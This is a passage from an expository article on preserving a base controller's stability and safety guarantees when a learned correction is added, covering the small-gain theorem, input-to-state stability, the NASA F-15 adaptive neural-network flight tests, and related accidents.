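# Preserving a trusted base policy's safety when a learned correction is added on top

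## The small-gain argument for adding a correction to a stable system

In control engineering and machine learning, people often improve a working system by leaving it unchanged and adding a learned component on top. The existing system is the *base policy*, a controller or model that its operators have tested or proved correct and already trust. (A policy is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does.) The learned component is the *correction*. Examples include a neural network that adjusts the commands of an aircraft's flight controller, a residual policy whose output a robot adds to that of its ordinary controller, and the change that fine-tuning makes to a language model's weights.

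A base policy usually comes with some assurance, such as a proof that an aircraft returns to level flight after a gust. That assurance covers the base policy acting alone. Whether it still holds when a correction is added depends on the correction's *authority*, which is how much it can change what the system does. For a large class of systems, the small-gain theorem from control theory can give a numerical limit on that authority. The theorem goes back to Zames's *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems* (1966), and the reasoning behind it takes only school algebra to follow.

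### Loops and gain

A controller and the system it controls form a *closed loop*. A thermostat switches the heating according to the room's temperature, and the heating changes the temperature the thermostat reads next. An added correction joins this loop, so it responds to the effects of its own earlier outputs. A small push can therefore return as a larger one, as when a microphone picks up the loudspeaker it feeds.

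Checking the parts separately does not show whether the combined system is stable. A system is *stable* if bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations, or if its state returns to its target once the disturbances stop. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Input–Output Stability*, a chapter of a control engineering handbook, that two stable components can form an unstable loop, and that a loop can be stable even when some of its components are not.

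It is more useful to check how strongly each part amplifies its input. The *gain* of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal's size. "Size" can mean the signal's peak value, which suits questions about amplitude, or a sum of squares over time, which suits questions about energy. A system has finite gain if there are constants γ and β such that, at every time t, the size of its output up to t is at most γ times the size of its input up to t, plus β. The constant β allows for a nonzero output when the input is zero. Because sizes are measured only up to time t, the proof does not have to assume at the outset that the signals stay finite.

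### The theorem and why it holds

The small-gain theorem applies to two systems, with gains γ1 and γ2, connected in a loop so that each receives the other's output. If γ1 × γ2 is less than 1, the loop is stable and has finite gain.

A disturbance of size 1 has size at most γ1γ2 after one trip around the loop through both systems, at most (γ1γ2)² after two trips, and so on. If the product γ1γ2 is below 1, the disturbance shrinks on every trip and dies out. With a product of 0.8, for example, the original disturbance and all its echoes add up to at most 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the product is 1 or more, this sum has no upper limit and the argument doesn't guarantee stability.

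The picture of separate echoes is exact only for linear systems, in which the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. The proof manages without it. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, wrote the theorem out for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and their argument takes a few lines. Let e1 and e2 be disturbances that enter from outside, and u1 and u2 the total signals that enter the two systems. Each system receives an outside disturbance plus whatever the other one puts out, so, writing |·| for the size of a signal up to time t,

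|u1| ≤ |e1| + γ2|u2| + β2

|u2| ≤ |e2| + γ1|u1| + β1

Putting the second line into the first and collecting the u1 terms gives

(1 − γ1γ2) |u1| ≤ |e1| + γ2(|e2| + β1) + β2

When γ1γ2 is below 1, the bracket on the left is positive, and dividing by it bounds u1 in terms of the outside disturbances alone. The same steps bound u2. When γ1γ2 is 1 or more, the inequality still holds but does not bound u1.

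This argument does not depend on how either system works inside, and Zames set out to remove that dependence. The earlier tools, which Nyquist and Bode developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1930s and 1940s after Black's feedback amplifier of 1927, dealt with linear systems. Zames assumed neither linearity nor behaviour that stays the same over time. The theorem's main attraction for a learned correction is that it requires only an upper bound on the correction's gain, even though a neural network is nonlinear and keeps changing while it learns.

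One of the two systems is the base policy together with whatever it controls, and its gain γ1 measures how far an added command can move the state. The other is the correction, which takes the state as input and outputs an added command. The *margin*, the largest correction for which the guarantee holds, is 1/γ1. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a lecture from a workshop on robust control, also defines the margin as one over the gain of the known part of the loop.

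### One example in full

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, and let x' be that distance one time step later. Left alone, the quantity drifts away by 20 percent per step. A controller can add a command u:

x' = 1.2x + u

The base policy is u = −0.7x, which gives x' = 0.5x. The closed-loop factor is therefore 0.5, so an error of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125.

Now add a correction c about which nothing is certain except that its size never exceeds g|x|. The system becomes x' = 0.5x + c. The worst that c can do is push straight away from the target at full strength, and in that case

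|x'| ≤ (0.5 + g)|x|

The error shrinks at every step if g < 0.5. The small-gain theorem gives the same bound. A constant push of 1 on the base loop moves the state towards 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and no other push of that size moves it further, so the base loop has gain 2. The correction has gain g, and the theorem requires the product of the two gains to be below 1, so 2g < 1, or g < 0.5. Since the base policy's command has size 0.7|x|, the correction can be up to about 71 percent as strong as the base policy.

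The guarantee weakens as g grows, well before it fails at g = 0.5. Suppose a disturbance of size at most D acts on the system at every step. Then |x'| ≤ (0.5 + g)|x| + D, and the error ends up no larger than D/(0.5 − g), so the loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of at most 1/(0.5 − g). Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, gives the general form for linear systems, 1/(1/γ1 − γ2), which reduces to this expression when γ1 = 2 and γ2 = g.

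| Limit g on the correction | Worst-case factor per step | Steps to halve an error, at worst | Bound on disturbance amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | never | none |

It makes more sense to limit g according to the amplification the application can tolerate than to check only that g is below 0.5. At g = 0.49, the loop is stable, but in the worst case a gust has fifty times the effect it would have under the base policy alone. If the largest tolerable amplification is K, the limit is g ≤ 0.5 − 1/K. Tolerating twice the original amplification (K = 4) therefore allows g up to 0.25, half of the stability limit.

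### Limiting the amplitude instead

The engineer can also cap the correction at a fixed amplitude r, whatever the state. Then |x'| ≤ 0.5|x| + r, and after t steps from a starting error x0

|x| ≤ 0.5^t |x0| + 2r

The first term fades, and the state ends within 2r of its target, which is 0.2 for r = 0.1 and 20 for r = 10. This bound grows in proportion to the correction's authority, r, and the loop does not suddenly lose stability at any value of r.

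Eduardo Sontag introduced the general form of this property in 1989 and called it *input-to-state stability*. His *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* defines it as a bound on the deviation by the sum of two terms: one that depends on the starting point and fades with time, and one that depends only on the largest input so far. For a stable linear system, the second term is a constant times the largest input, here 2r. For a nonlinear system, it may be any increasing function that is zero when the input is zero.

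A correction with a gain limit must vanish at the target, so the state still converges exactly to the target if g is small enough. But the correction can be very large far from the target, and the state may diverge if g is even slightly too high. With an amplitude limit, the state may never quite settle, because the correction can keep pushing at the target, but far away the base policy moves the state back by more than the correction can push it out. A designer can impose both limits. With g = 0.8 and r = 0.1, for instance, the gain limit is too loose to guarantee convergence, but the amplitude limit still brings the state to within 0.2 of the target.

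This forgiving behaviour relies on a base policy whose pull keeps growing with distance, and not every stable loop has that. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, gives a counterexample that arises from an ordinary design method. The system, in continuous time, is dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)u, and the base policy u = −2x/(x² + 1) cancels the awkward term and leaves dx/dt = −x, which is stable from any starting point. Add a correction d to the command and the loop becomes

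dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)d

The correction's influence now grows with x², while the base policy's pull grows only with x. Starting at the target, a constant push of 0.4 moves the state to 0.5 and holds it there. A constant push of 0.6 leaves no resting point, and the state goes to infinity in finite time. Sontag shows that even a push that fades to zero can prevent the state from returning. The proof that the base policy is stable on its own is correct, but it doesn't guarantee stability once another input is added through the same actuator.

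A small change to the base policy, adding a further −x, fixes this. The loop becomes dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d, and the cubic term outgrows the correction term when x is large. A constant push of 1, which would have destabilised the original loop, now moves the state to about 0.57. Sontag proved that such a redesign exists for every system that feedback can stabilise and in which the command enters linearly.

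A system can also lose the property if its pull towards the target levels off. In the system dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u, which Sontag also discusses, the pull never exceeds about 1.57, so a constant push of 2 makes x grow without bound. Motors and control surfaces have limits too, so a base policy that is already near them has little force left to counteract a correction.

### The worst correction and the ordinary ones

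In the scalar example, the limit g < 0.5 cannot be raised without allowing some corrections that destabilize the system. The correction c = +0.5x gives x' = x, so an error never shrinks and a constant disturbance accumulates without end. A stronger correction in the same direction makes the error grow even without a disturbance.

NASA's lecture proves that, for linear systems in general, the loop is stable with every stable correction below the margin, and that above the margin at least one correction destabilises it. The proof constructs such a correction, which engineers can then test in a detailed simulation. One of the lecture's examples compares two controllers for the same simple system, assuming that the model may be wrong by 10 percent for slow signals and by more for fast ones. Model error is treated mathematically in the same way as a correction. The slower controller tolerates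 3.3 times the assumed error. The faster one is stable if the model is exact, but fails at 0.70 times the assumed error, with an oscillation at 199 radians per second. In another example, a simplified spinning satellite, the gain of the base loop is 10.05 and the margin is 0.0995, so a correction a tenth the size of the controller's own command can be enough to destabilise it, compared with 71 percent in the scalar example. How large a correction can safely be depends largely on the base policy, and an aggressive base policy may leave very little room for one.

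These results cover linear corrections, but a neural network is nonlinear. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* fills much of this gap with a modified condition that is both necessary and sufficient when the perturbations are nonlinear or change over time.

Still, a condition that is necessary for a whole set of corrections can be far too strict for a particular one. Take c = −gx, which pushes the state towards the target, so that x' = (0.5 − g)x. At g = 0.5, where a push in the other direction would prevent convergence, the state reaches the target in a single step. Up to g = 1, the loop settles at least as fast as it did under the base policy. Between 1 and 1.5, the state jumps from one side of the target to the other, but the error still shrinks. At g = 1.5, the state oscillates forever. The loop therefore converges with this correction at gains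 up to almost three times the small-gain limit, which is too strict here because gain measures the size of a correction and ignores its direction.

Tests that take direction into account can recover some of the difference. Ponomarev's paper uses a combined test, in which the loop is stable if, at each frequency, either the product of the gains is below 1 or the sum of the two phases stays clear of half a turn. A system's phase is how far it shifts an oscillation in time. Adapted to discrete steps and applied to the correction −gx, this test gives the true answer. The phases add up to half a turn only for a signal that changes sign at every step, so the gain condition is needed only for that signal. The base loop's gain there is 2/3, not 2, so the condition is (2/3)g < 1, or g < 1.5. Zames's paper already contained a theorem of this kind for loops whose two parts are "positive", which roughly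 means that output and input tend to point the same way.

Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, describe the small-gain theorem as known to be pessimistic, which is fair when the correction's direction is known. The direction of a learned correction is hard to guarantee, because a network trained to push towards the target may push the other way in a state that was not in its training data. A limit on the size of the correction, however, can hold in every state.

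### Stability is not the same as staying in a safe set

Keeping the state from ever crossing a limit, such as a wall, a maximum speed or a minimum height, is often more important than making it settle. *Control Barrier Functions (2019)*, a survey of methods for enforcing such limits, distinguishes stability, which concerns driving a system to a point, from safety, which concerns never leaving a *safe set* of states. Engineers call a set *invariant* if a system that starts inside it stays inside it.

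In the scalar example, let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1 and let the correction have amplitude at most r. From inside the set, the next state satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.5 + r, so the system never leaves if r ≤ 0.5. This limit is also exact. With r = 0.6, a state at 1 can move to 1.1 and then towards 1.2. The loop is still as stable as before, in the sense that bounded pushes produce bounded deviations, but it is no longer safe. Disturbances count towards the same limit, so if they can reach 0.2 per step, only 0.3 remains for the correction.

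At r = 0.6, the guarantee still holds for a larger set, since a state that starts within |x| ≤ 1.2 stays there. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) defines *input-to-state safety* roughly as staying inside an enlarged set that grows with the disturbance and shrinks back to the original when the disturbance is zero. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to robots whose commands carry a bounded error. This weaker guarantee may be acceptable if the edge of the original set already left some clearance, but not if that edge was the wall itself.

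Conversely, the state can stay within |x| ≤ 1 without converging. Under the correction c = +0.5x, with no disturbance, it remains at its initial value.

A loop with more than one variable can leave its safe set even if it converges. Suppose a position p and a second quantity q update at each step by p' = 0.5p + 2q and q' = 0.5q. Both go to zero from any start. But from p = 0 and q = 1, the position's next five values are 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.625, so it starts on target and breaks the limit |p| ≤ 1 at the first step.

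The usual tool for both questions is a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity V whose steady decrease proves that a system settles. In the standard form given by Doll and Shames, V is continuous, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If V never increases along the system's path, the target is stable, and if V strictly decreases, the state also converges. In the scalar example, V = |x| works because the base policy halves it at every step. Under a correction of amplitude r, V still falls whenever it is above 2r. Sontag and Yuan Wang showed more generally that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function that decreases apart from an allowance that depends on the size of the input.

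A Lyapunov function also gives safe sets, because a system that cannot increase V cannot leave the region where V is below a given level. In the two-variable example, V = |p| + 5|q| falls by at least 10 percent per step. A system that starts with |p| + 5|q| ≤ 1 therefore stays in that region, and |p| never exceeds 1. The start at p = 0 and q = 1 has V = 5, so this guarantee did not cover it. The shape of these sets depends on V rather than on the wall, so the designer has to fit one inside the true safe set and give up the starting points that it leaves out.

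### What has to be known in advance

The arithmetic above assumed that the coefficient is exactly 1.2. If it is actually 1.4, the base policy multiplies errors by 0.7 per step instead of 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.3. A correction that the engineer approved at g = 0.4 can then make errors grow by 10 percent per step. An error in the coefficient affects the state exactly as a correction of the same size would, so the model error and the correction's authority must together fit within the original margin of 0.5.

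Chen, Ghai and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the controller starts without a model and has to learn one while the system runs. Earlier lower bounds show that the gain of such a loop must grow exponentially with the number of state variables d, so the small-gain margin shrinks towards zero as d grows. The team's algorithm probes the system with large commands and computes a stabilising controller from the responses. If the commands can act on every variable directly, it tolerates deviations from a linear model of up to 1/(12√d), about 0.028 for nine variables, which is far more than the small-gain argument allows. However, its guaranteed bound on disturbance amplification still grows exponentially with d, so it does not replace a model and base policy that have already been checked.

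The proof for the base policy must also bound the effect of an added command on the state, because Sontag's example shows that a system can be stable on its own and still have no useful tolerance for an added command. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) starts from such a bound for a robot arm and derives an "admissible residual budget", the largest disturbance for which the base controller keeps the tracking error within a chosen radius. In the scalar example, the budget for a radius R is R/2.

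Finally, something has to enforce the limit on the correction. The theorem requires the limit to hold in every state the system might reach, and small corrections during testing don't guarantee that. For an amplitude limit, one line of code can clip the network's output to the range from −r to r before it reaches the actuator. A gain limit is harder to enforce because the permitted range has to narrow as the state approaches its target, so the code must rely on a measurement of x. If the sensor can be wrong by m, the code may allow a correction as large as g(|x| + m). The extra gm is small, but it does not vanish at the target, so exact convergence is no longer guaranteed.

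## A neural network added to an F-15's flight controls

In early 2006, NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California began flight tests of an F-15 with a neural network in its flight controls that kept learning during flight. The Intelligent Flight Control System project aimed to help a pilot keep control after damage or a mechanical failure. Nobody could know in advance what the network would learn, so the engineers limited its authority.

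### The controller and the network beside it

Aircraft 837 was a heavily modified F-15B with canards, small extra surfaces ahead of the wing. Four redundant computer channels connected the stick to the control surfaces, with no mechanical link. The channels held two sets of control laws from Boeing, a research controller that was the base policy and a conventional controller that was the fallback.

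The research controller first converts the pilot's stick movement into the rotation that an aircraft with good handling would make. It then uses a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which control-surface positions should produce that rotation. Because the model is imperfect, a feedback term responds to the remaining error.

The neural network ran on a separate, single-channel processor. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, explains that using one channel kept the hardware and software simpler but added risk, because no backup could take over if the processor failed. *F-15 IFCS*, a set of slides by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, places the network's software in a lower assurance class than the control laws.

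Pitch, roll and yaw each had their own network. Each network computed an angular acceleration as a weighted sum of its inputs, using adjustable weights, and the controller combined the result with its own command. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the pitch error and the roll command. While the weights stay fixed, adding such a network has the same effect as changing the controller's own gains and adding some new links between the axes.

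The weights changed up to 80 times a second, according to the rule

dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

Here W is a weight, B is the input it multiplies, and Z is a learning signal calculated from the tracking error (the difference between the desired and actual rotation). G sets the speed of learning, and L sets the strength of the damping term. The first term moves the weight in the direction that should reduce the error. The second, the damping term, pulls the weight back towards zero, and it outweighs the first whenever |W| is greater than |B|/L. A weight that starts small therefore cannot grow past the largest value of |B|/L, however long the error lasts. Both terms contain Z, so when the error reaches zero, learning stops and the weight keeps its value.

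### Limits on the network's authority

The engineers capped the size of every weight. Each weight multiplies an input, so the caps also limit the network's gain. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe the caps as a way to limit the system's authority in its first flight tests. They do not derive the caps from a stability margin.

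Dead zones controlled when the network could learn. If the error feeding a weight was below a threshold, the weight did not change. To choose the thresholds, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator with a healthy aircraft and set each threshold at 120 percent of the errors they recorded. The network should then learn almost nothing on a healthy aircraft, but start learning when a failure produces larger errors.

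Neither measure protects against a fault in the network's processor. The engineers worried most about a *hardover*, a false command that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. They already had a monitor that switched to the conventional controller if acceleration, angle of attack or another quantity left a permitted range, but it did not react in time. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never tripped, because the lateral acceleration stayed below the threshold. The pilots wanted any disengagement to change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways.

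NASA wanted the network to be able to use the full travel of the surfaces after a failure. A fixed amplitude limit, the simplest remedy, could have prevented that if it was low enough to make a hardover harmless. The team instead built a *floating limiter*, which places a window around the network's current command. The command can change at any speed inside the window, but the window follows it only at a slow *drift rate*. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter holds it to the drift rate, stops the network from learning and starts a timer. When the timer runs out, the aircraft reverts to the conventional controller. It also reverts if the command goes outside a fixed outer range.

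Larson and colleagues give these settings, with the drift rates for a tail surface stuck at its normal position:

| Setting | Pitch | Roll |
|---|---|---|
| Window size (degrees/s²) | 52 | 200 |
| Drift rate before a failure (degrees/s³) | 1 | 1 |
| Drift rate once the failure has settled (degrees/s³) | 90 | 500 |
| Time allowed at the edge (s) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Outer range (degrees/s²) | 300 | 775 |

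The limiter allows the network to make large corrections only if they build up gradually. If the processor fails after the pitch command has been steady, the false command can jump by at most 52 degrees/s², and the window can drift by another 9 degrees/s² in the tenth of a second before reversion. At most about 61 degrees/s² of the false command therefore reaches the controller, which is a fifth of the outer range. A genuine command that builds up steadily over four seconds can use the whole range.

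In a simulated hardover with the left tail surface stuck, the peak vertical acceleration was about 2.5 g with the limiter and 8.5 g without it. The team inserted a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run took a part of the airframe above 80 percent of its design load, they did not fly that condition unless further analysis traced the excess to the simulated stick inputs. The team relied on these simulations for assurance, and the remaining 20 percent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller.

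Larson and colleagues let the limiter pass commands that swing back and forth inside the window, reasoning that these would not last long enough in any direction to cause problems. That is reasonable for structural loads, but an oscillation can be a problem for the pilot well before it threatens the airframe.

### Flights with a frozen tail surface

The F-15's *stabilators*, its movable horizontal tail surfaces, provide most of the control in both pitch and roll. To simulate a jam, the flight computers held the left one still at 0, −2 or −4 degrees from its trim position, the setting for steady flight. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching moment and also rolled the aircraft, so moving the stick forwards or backwards caused more roll than pitch. Once the controls had rebalanced the aircraft, it responded to small stick movements in nearly the same way at all three angles.

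Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the handling is satisfactory. A 7 means the pilot cannot achieve adequate performance even with the maximum tolerable effort. The ratings below are for fine tracking, the precise part of the task.

| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
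|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| Frozen at −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| Frozen at −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

The network performed best in Pilot A's flight at −2 degrees, where it cut the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30 percent near the aircraft's natural frequency and made the pitch response quicker. Pilot A said, "I don't feel the coupling."

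For Pilot B, however, the aircraft developed a *pilot-induced oscillation* in roll when the stabilator was frozen at trim and at −2 degrees. In such an oscillation, the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements fall out of step and sustain each other. The base policy alone had earned a 3 or a 4 with the stabilator frozen in the same positions. The network had made a manageable aircraft considerably worse to fly, although no hardware had failed.

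### Two weights and a dead zone

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the network's weights from the end of each flight into a linear model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. In Pilot B's two bad flights, the roll response fell off sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second, unlike a normal aircraft's. WQ4, the weight that fed roll information into the pitch axis, contributed by far the most to this drop. WP1, a weight in the roll network, could offset its effect.

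| Pilot B, −2° case | WQ4 | WP1 | Roll response in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| As flown | 0.33 | −0.15 | abnormal |
| WQ4 set to zero | 0 | −0.15 | closer to normal, but roll commands disturb pitch more |
| WP1 moved to its limit | 0.33 | −0.50 | as desired |

WQ4 helped by reducing the pitching that roll commands caused. It did harm only when WP1 was too small to balance it. In the flight at −4 degrees, WQ4 was also fairly high, but WP1 offset it and Pilot B had no oscillation.

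The cap on WP1 would have allowed the better value, but the dead zone kept the network from reaching it. Formation flying is mainly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed below the learning threshold even while the aircraft was oscillating in roll, so WP1 barely moved after its initial adjustment when the failure began. The engineers had chosen the threshold to prevent needless learning on a healthy aircraft, but on a damaged one it blocked learning that the pilot needed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the dead zone should be smaller, though not so small that the system became too sensitive.

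Lowering the cap on each weight would not have cleanly solved the problem either, because any cap that permits the good pair of values, 0.33 and −0.50, also permits the bad pair, 0.33 and −0.15. To exclude the bad pair, the engineers would have needed either a tighter limit on WQ4, which would have meant more coupling, or a rule that took both weights into account. The existing caps may also have limited pitch tracking, since WQ1, which scaled the main pitch command, often reached its limit of −0.5.

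### A destabilised aircraft

The network did much better in another test, where the base policy was close to failure. The canards normally move with the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The engineers could make the aircraft progressively less stable in pitch by multiplying that movement by a negative number. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how much stability remained. The gain margin below, converted from decibels, shows how far the strength of the control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The phase margin shows how much extra lag the loop could tolerate, in degrees of an oscillation's cycle.

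| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall in gain, network off | Network on | Phase margin, network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

In this test, the correction restored most of a margin that the simulated damage had removed. The small-gain argument cannot predict this benefit because it does not account for a correction's direction.

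These margins apply when the network's weights are held at their average over one test manoeuvre, but in flight the weights kept changing. At a multiplier of −1.5, the pilot made a second *frequency sweep*, moving the stick back and forth faster and faster. The weights changed again, and WQ1 reached its limit. The aircraft matched the desired response more closely, but the strength of the loop kept rising, which reduces the margin at high frequencies and could eventually make the airframe vibrate. The network had no measurement of its stability margin, so it could respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations appeared. Pilots do not normally fly frequency sweeps, but Bosworth notes that gusts or abrupt evasive manoeuvres might have a similar effect.

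### The redesigned network

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identified a more basic fault in the first design. One of the network's inputs was the output of the controller's feedback term, which came from the same tracking error as the learning signal. The input and the learning signal therefore usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction only. Commands from the network also reached the flight computer 0.05 to 0.06 seconds late. This delay created errors that the network could not remove, and those errors made the weight grow. The higher gain then caused oscillations, which produced more errors. The caps and wide dead zones were partly meant to limit this growth.

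The new design removed that input. It also replaced each axis's separate dead zones with a single one. In the old roll network, one dead zone had blocked almost all of its signal while another let almost everything through, so some weights adapted while others did not change. The new roll threshold was an error of 2 degrees per second. The network now learned more slowly during large, rapid manoeuvres, and every weight shrank slightly at each step, whether or not there was an error.

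| Left stabilator frozen at trim | Average fine-tracking rating |
|---|---|
| No network | 4 |
| First network | 5 |
| Redesigned network | 3 |

In a separate test in which the pilot banked from one side to the other, the largest roll error was about 14 degrees per second without a network, about the same or worse with the first network, and 7 with the redesigned one. The redesigned network used much larger roll commands than the first, so the size of the commands alone would have been a poor guide to which network was safer. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data, which is fair because these averages cover so few flights.

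### What the Lyapunov proof covered

Both networks came with a Lyapunov proof that, according to Larson and colleagues and Burken and colleagues, ensures that the tracking error and the network's weights remain bounded. Both teams base the controller on earlier work by Rysdyk and Calise, and Burken's team credits the proof to that work. The guarantee could therefore hold whether the network made the handling better or worse than it was under the base policy alone.

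An oscillation can continue indefinitely without the error ever exceeding a fixed bound. During Pilot B's oscillation, the roll errors stayed under a threshold only 20 percent above the errors of a healthy aircraft in moderately aggressive manoeuvres. Any bound loose enough to allow those manoeuvres would also have allowed the oscillation. The dead zone also kept WP1 fixed throughout, so the update rule could not correct the problem.

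The guarantee also leaves out the pilot's reactions. The tracking error is the difference between the aircraft's response and that of a reference model, which takes the stick position as its input. A bound on that error does not restrict how the pilot moves the stick. But a pilot in formation watches the other aircraft and corrects continually, which creates a second closed loop around the flight controller's. The outer loop's stability depends on how strongly and quickly the pilot reacts, and pilots react more strongly as the task becomes more demanding.

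Earlier simulations had not tested this outer loop. Burken, Williams-Hayes and colleagues simulated the aircraft with and without the network after a stabilator jammed, using pre-recorded stick movements. The network reduced the disturbance in vertical acceleration during rolls by about 40 percent. The recorded movements couldn't respond to the aircraft, so the simulations could not produce a pilot-induced oscillation.

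Pilots also learn. With the network off and the stabilator frozen at trim, Pilot A rated the aircraft a 5 on the first attempt and a 3 on a later date. The pilots had begun, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. That habit made pitch and roll errors occur together, which could affect how the network adjusted its weights. The pilot and the network were each adapting to an aircraft that the other was changing, an interaction Bosworth notes in the slides. A proof for the whole system would need an assumption about how pilots react and learn, which is much harder to justify than a limit on the network's output.

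### The X-15 and the 737 MAX

An earlier adaptive system, which had no neural network, had contributed to a fatal accident. The controller on the third X-15, a rocket plane, automatically raised its gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records that the gain often strayed above or below this critical value. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide an oscillation, so that the gain rose further when it should have fallen. On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment upset the aircraft's systems, and Major Michael Adams later lost control and entered a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system began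 driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation and judge that switching the adaptive system off when Adams took manual control would probably have prevented it. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), call it the only fatal aerospace flight accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

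The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was a hand-written rule, not a learned one. It tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first limited it to moving the tail 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016, the year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS could also work at low speeds. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two airliners, and both crashed, killing 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found in 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety and hazard assessments as the design changed. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted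 certification documents detailing the higher limit to the Federal Aviation Administration, and that key certification engineers there did not know about it. Boeing had tested unintended activation in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that those tests moved the tail without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the same fault would set off.

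## A learned policy averaged with a robust controller

*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) derives a relation between a learned policy's authority and the region in which the system should stay. The learned policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The base policy is a controller designed to withstand disturbances, and the analysis treats the learned policy as another disturbance. The F-15 engineers, by contrast, capped their network's weights without deriving the caps from a stability margin.

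### The mixing rule

At every moment each policy computes a command, and the system receives a weighted average of the two:

u = 1/(1+λ) · u_learned + λ/(1+λ) · u_base

At λ = 0 the learned policy has full control, at λ = 1 it has half the weight, and at λ = 4 it has a fifth. Writing w for the learned share, 1/(1+λ), the rule becomes

u = u_base + w(u_learned − u_base)

Averaging is therefore the same as adding a correction to the base policy. The correction is the difference between the two commands, scaled by w.

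The team mainly wanted to make learning more reliable, because training runs that differ only in their random starting values can produce very different policies. Averaging multiplies the variance from the learning updates by w², which reduces it to 4 percent at λ = 4. It also biases the result towards the base policy. Even if the learner finds the best possible policy, the mixture can be as much as λ/(1+λ) of the way from that policy to the base policy, which is 80 percent at λ = 4.

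### From a Lyapunov function to a radius

The base policy comes from *H-infinity control*, which looks for the controller that minimises the largest energy gain from any disturbance to chosen outputs, such as the tracking error. For a linear model, the designer solves a matrix equation for a matrix P, which gives both the controller and a Lyapunov function, V = sᵀPs, where s is the state.

The real system is not exactly linear, so Cheng and colleagues write it as

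ds/dt = As + Bu + d

Here A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how commands affect it, and d collects everything the linear model gets wrong. Three effects determine how V changes:

- The base policy makes V fall at a rate of at least σ|s|², where σ is larger for a more robust design.
- If the model error d never exceeds D, it can raise V at a rate of at most 2|P||s|D.
- If the two policies' commands never differ by more than C, the correction can raise V at a rate of at most 2w|PB||s|C.

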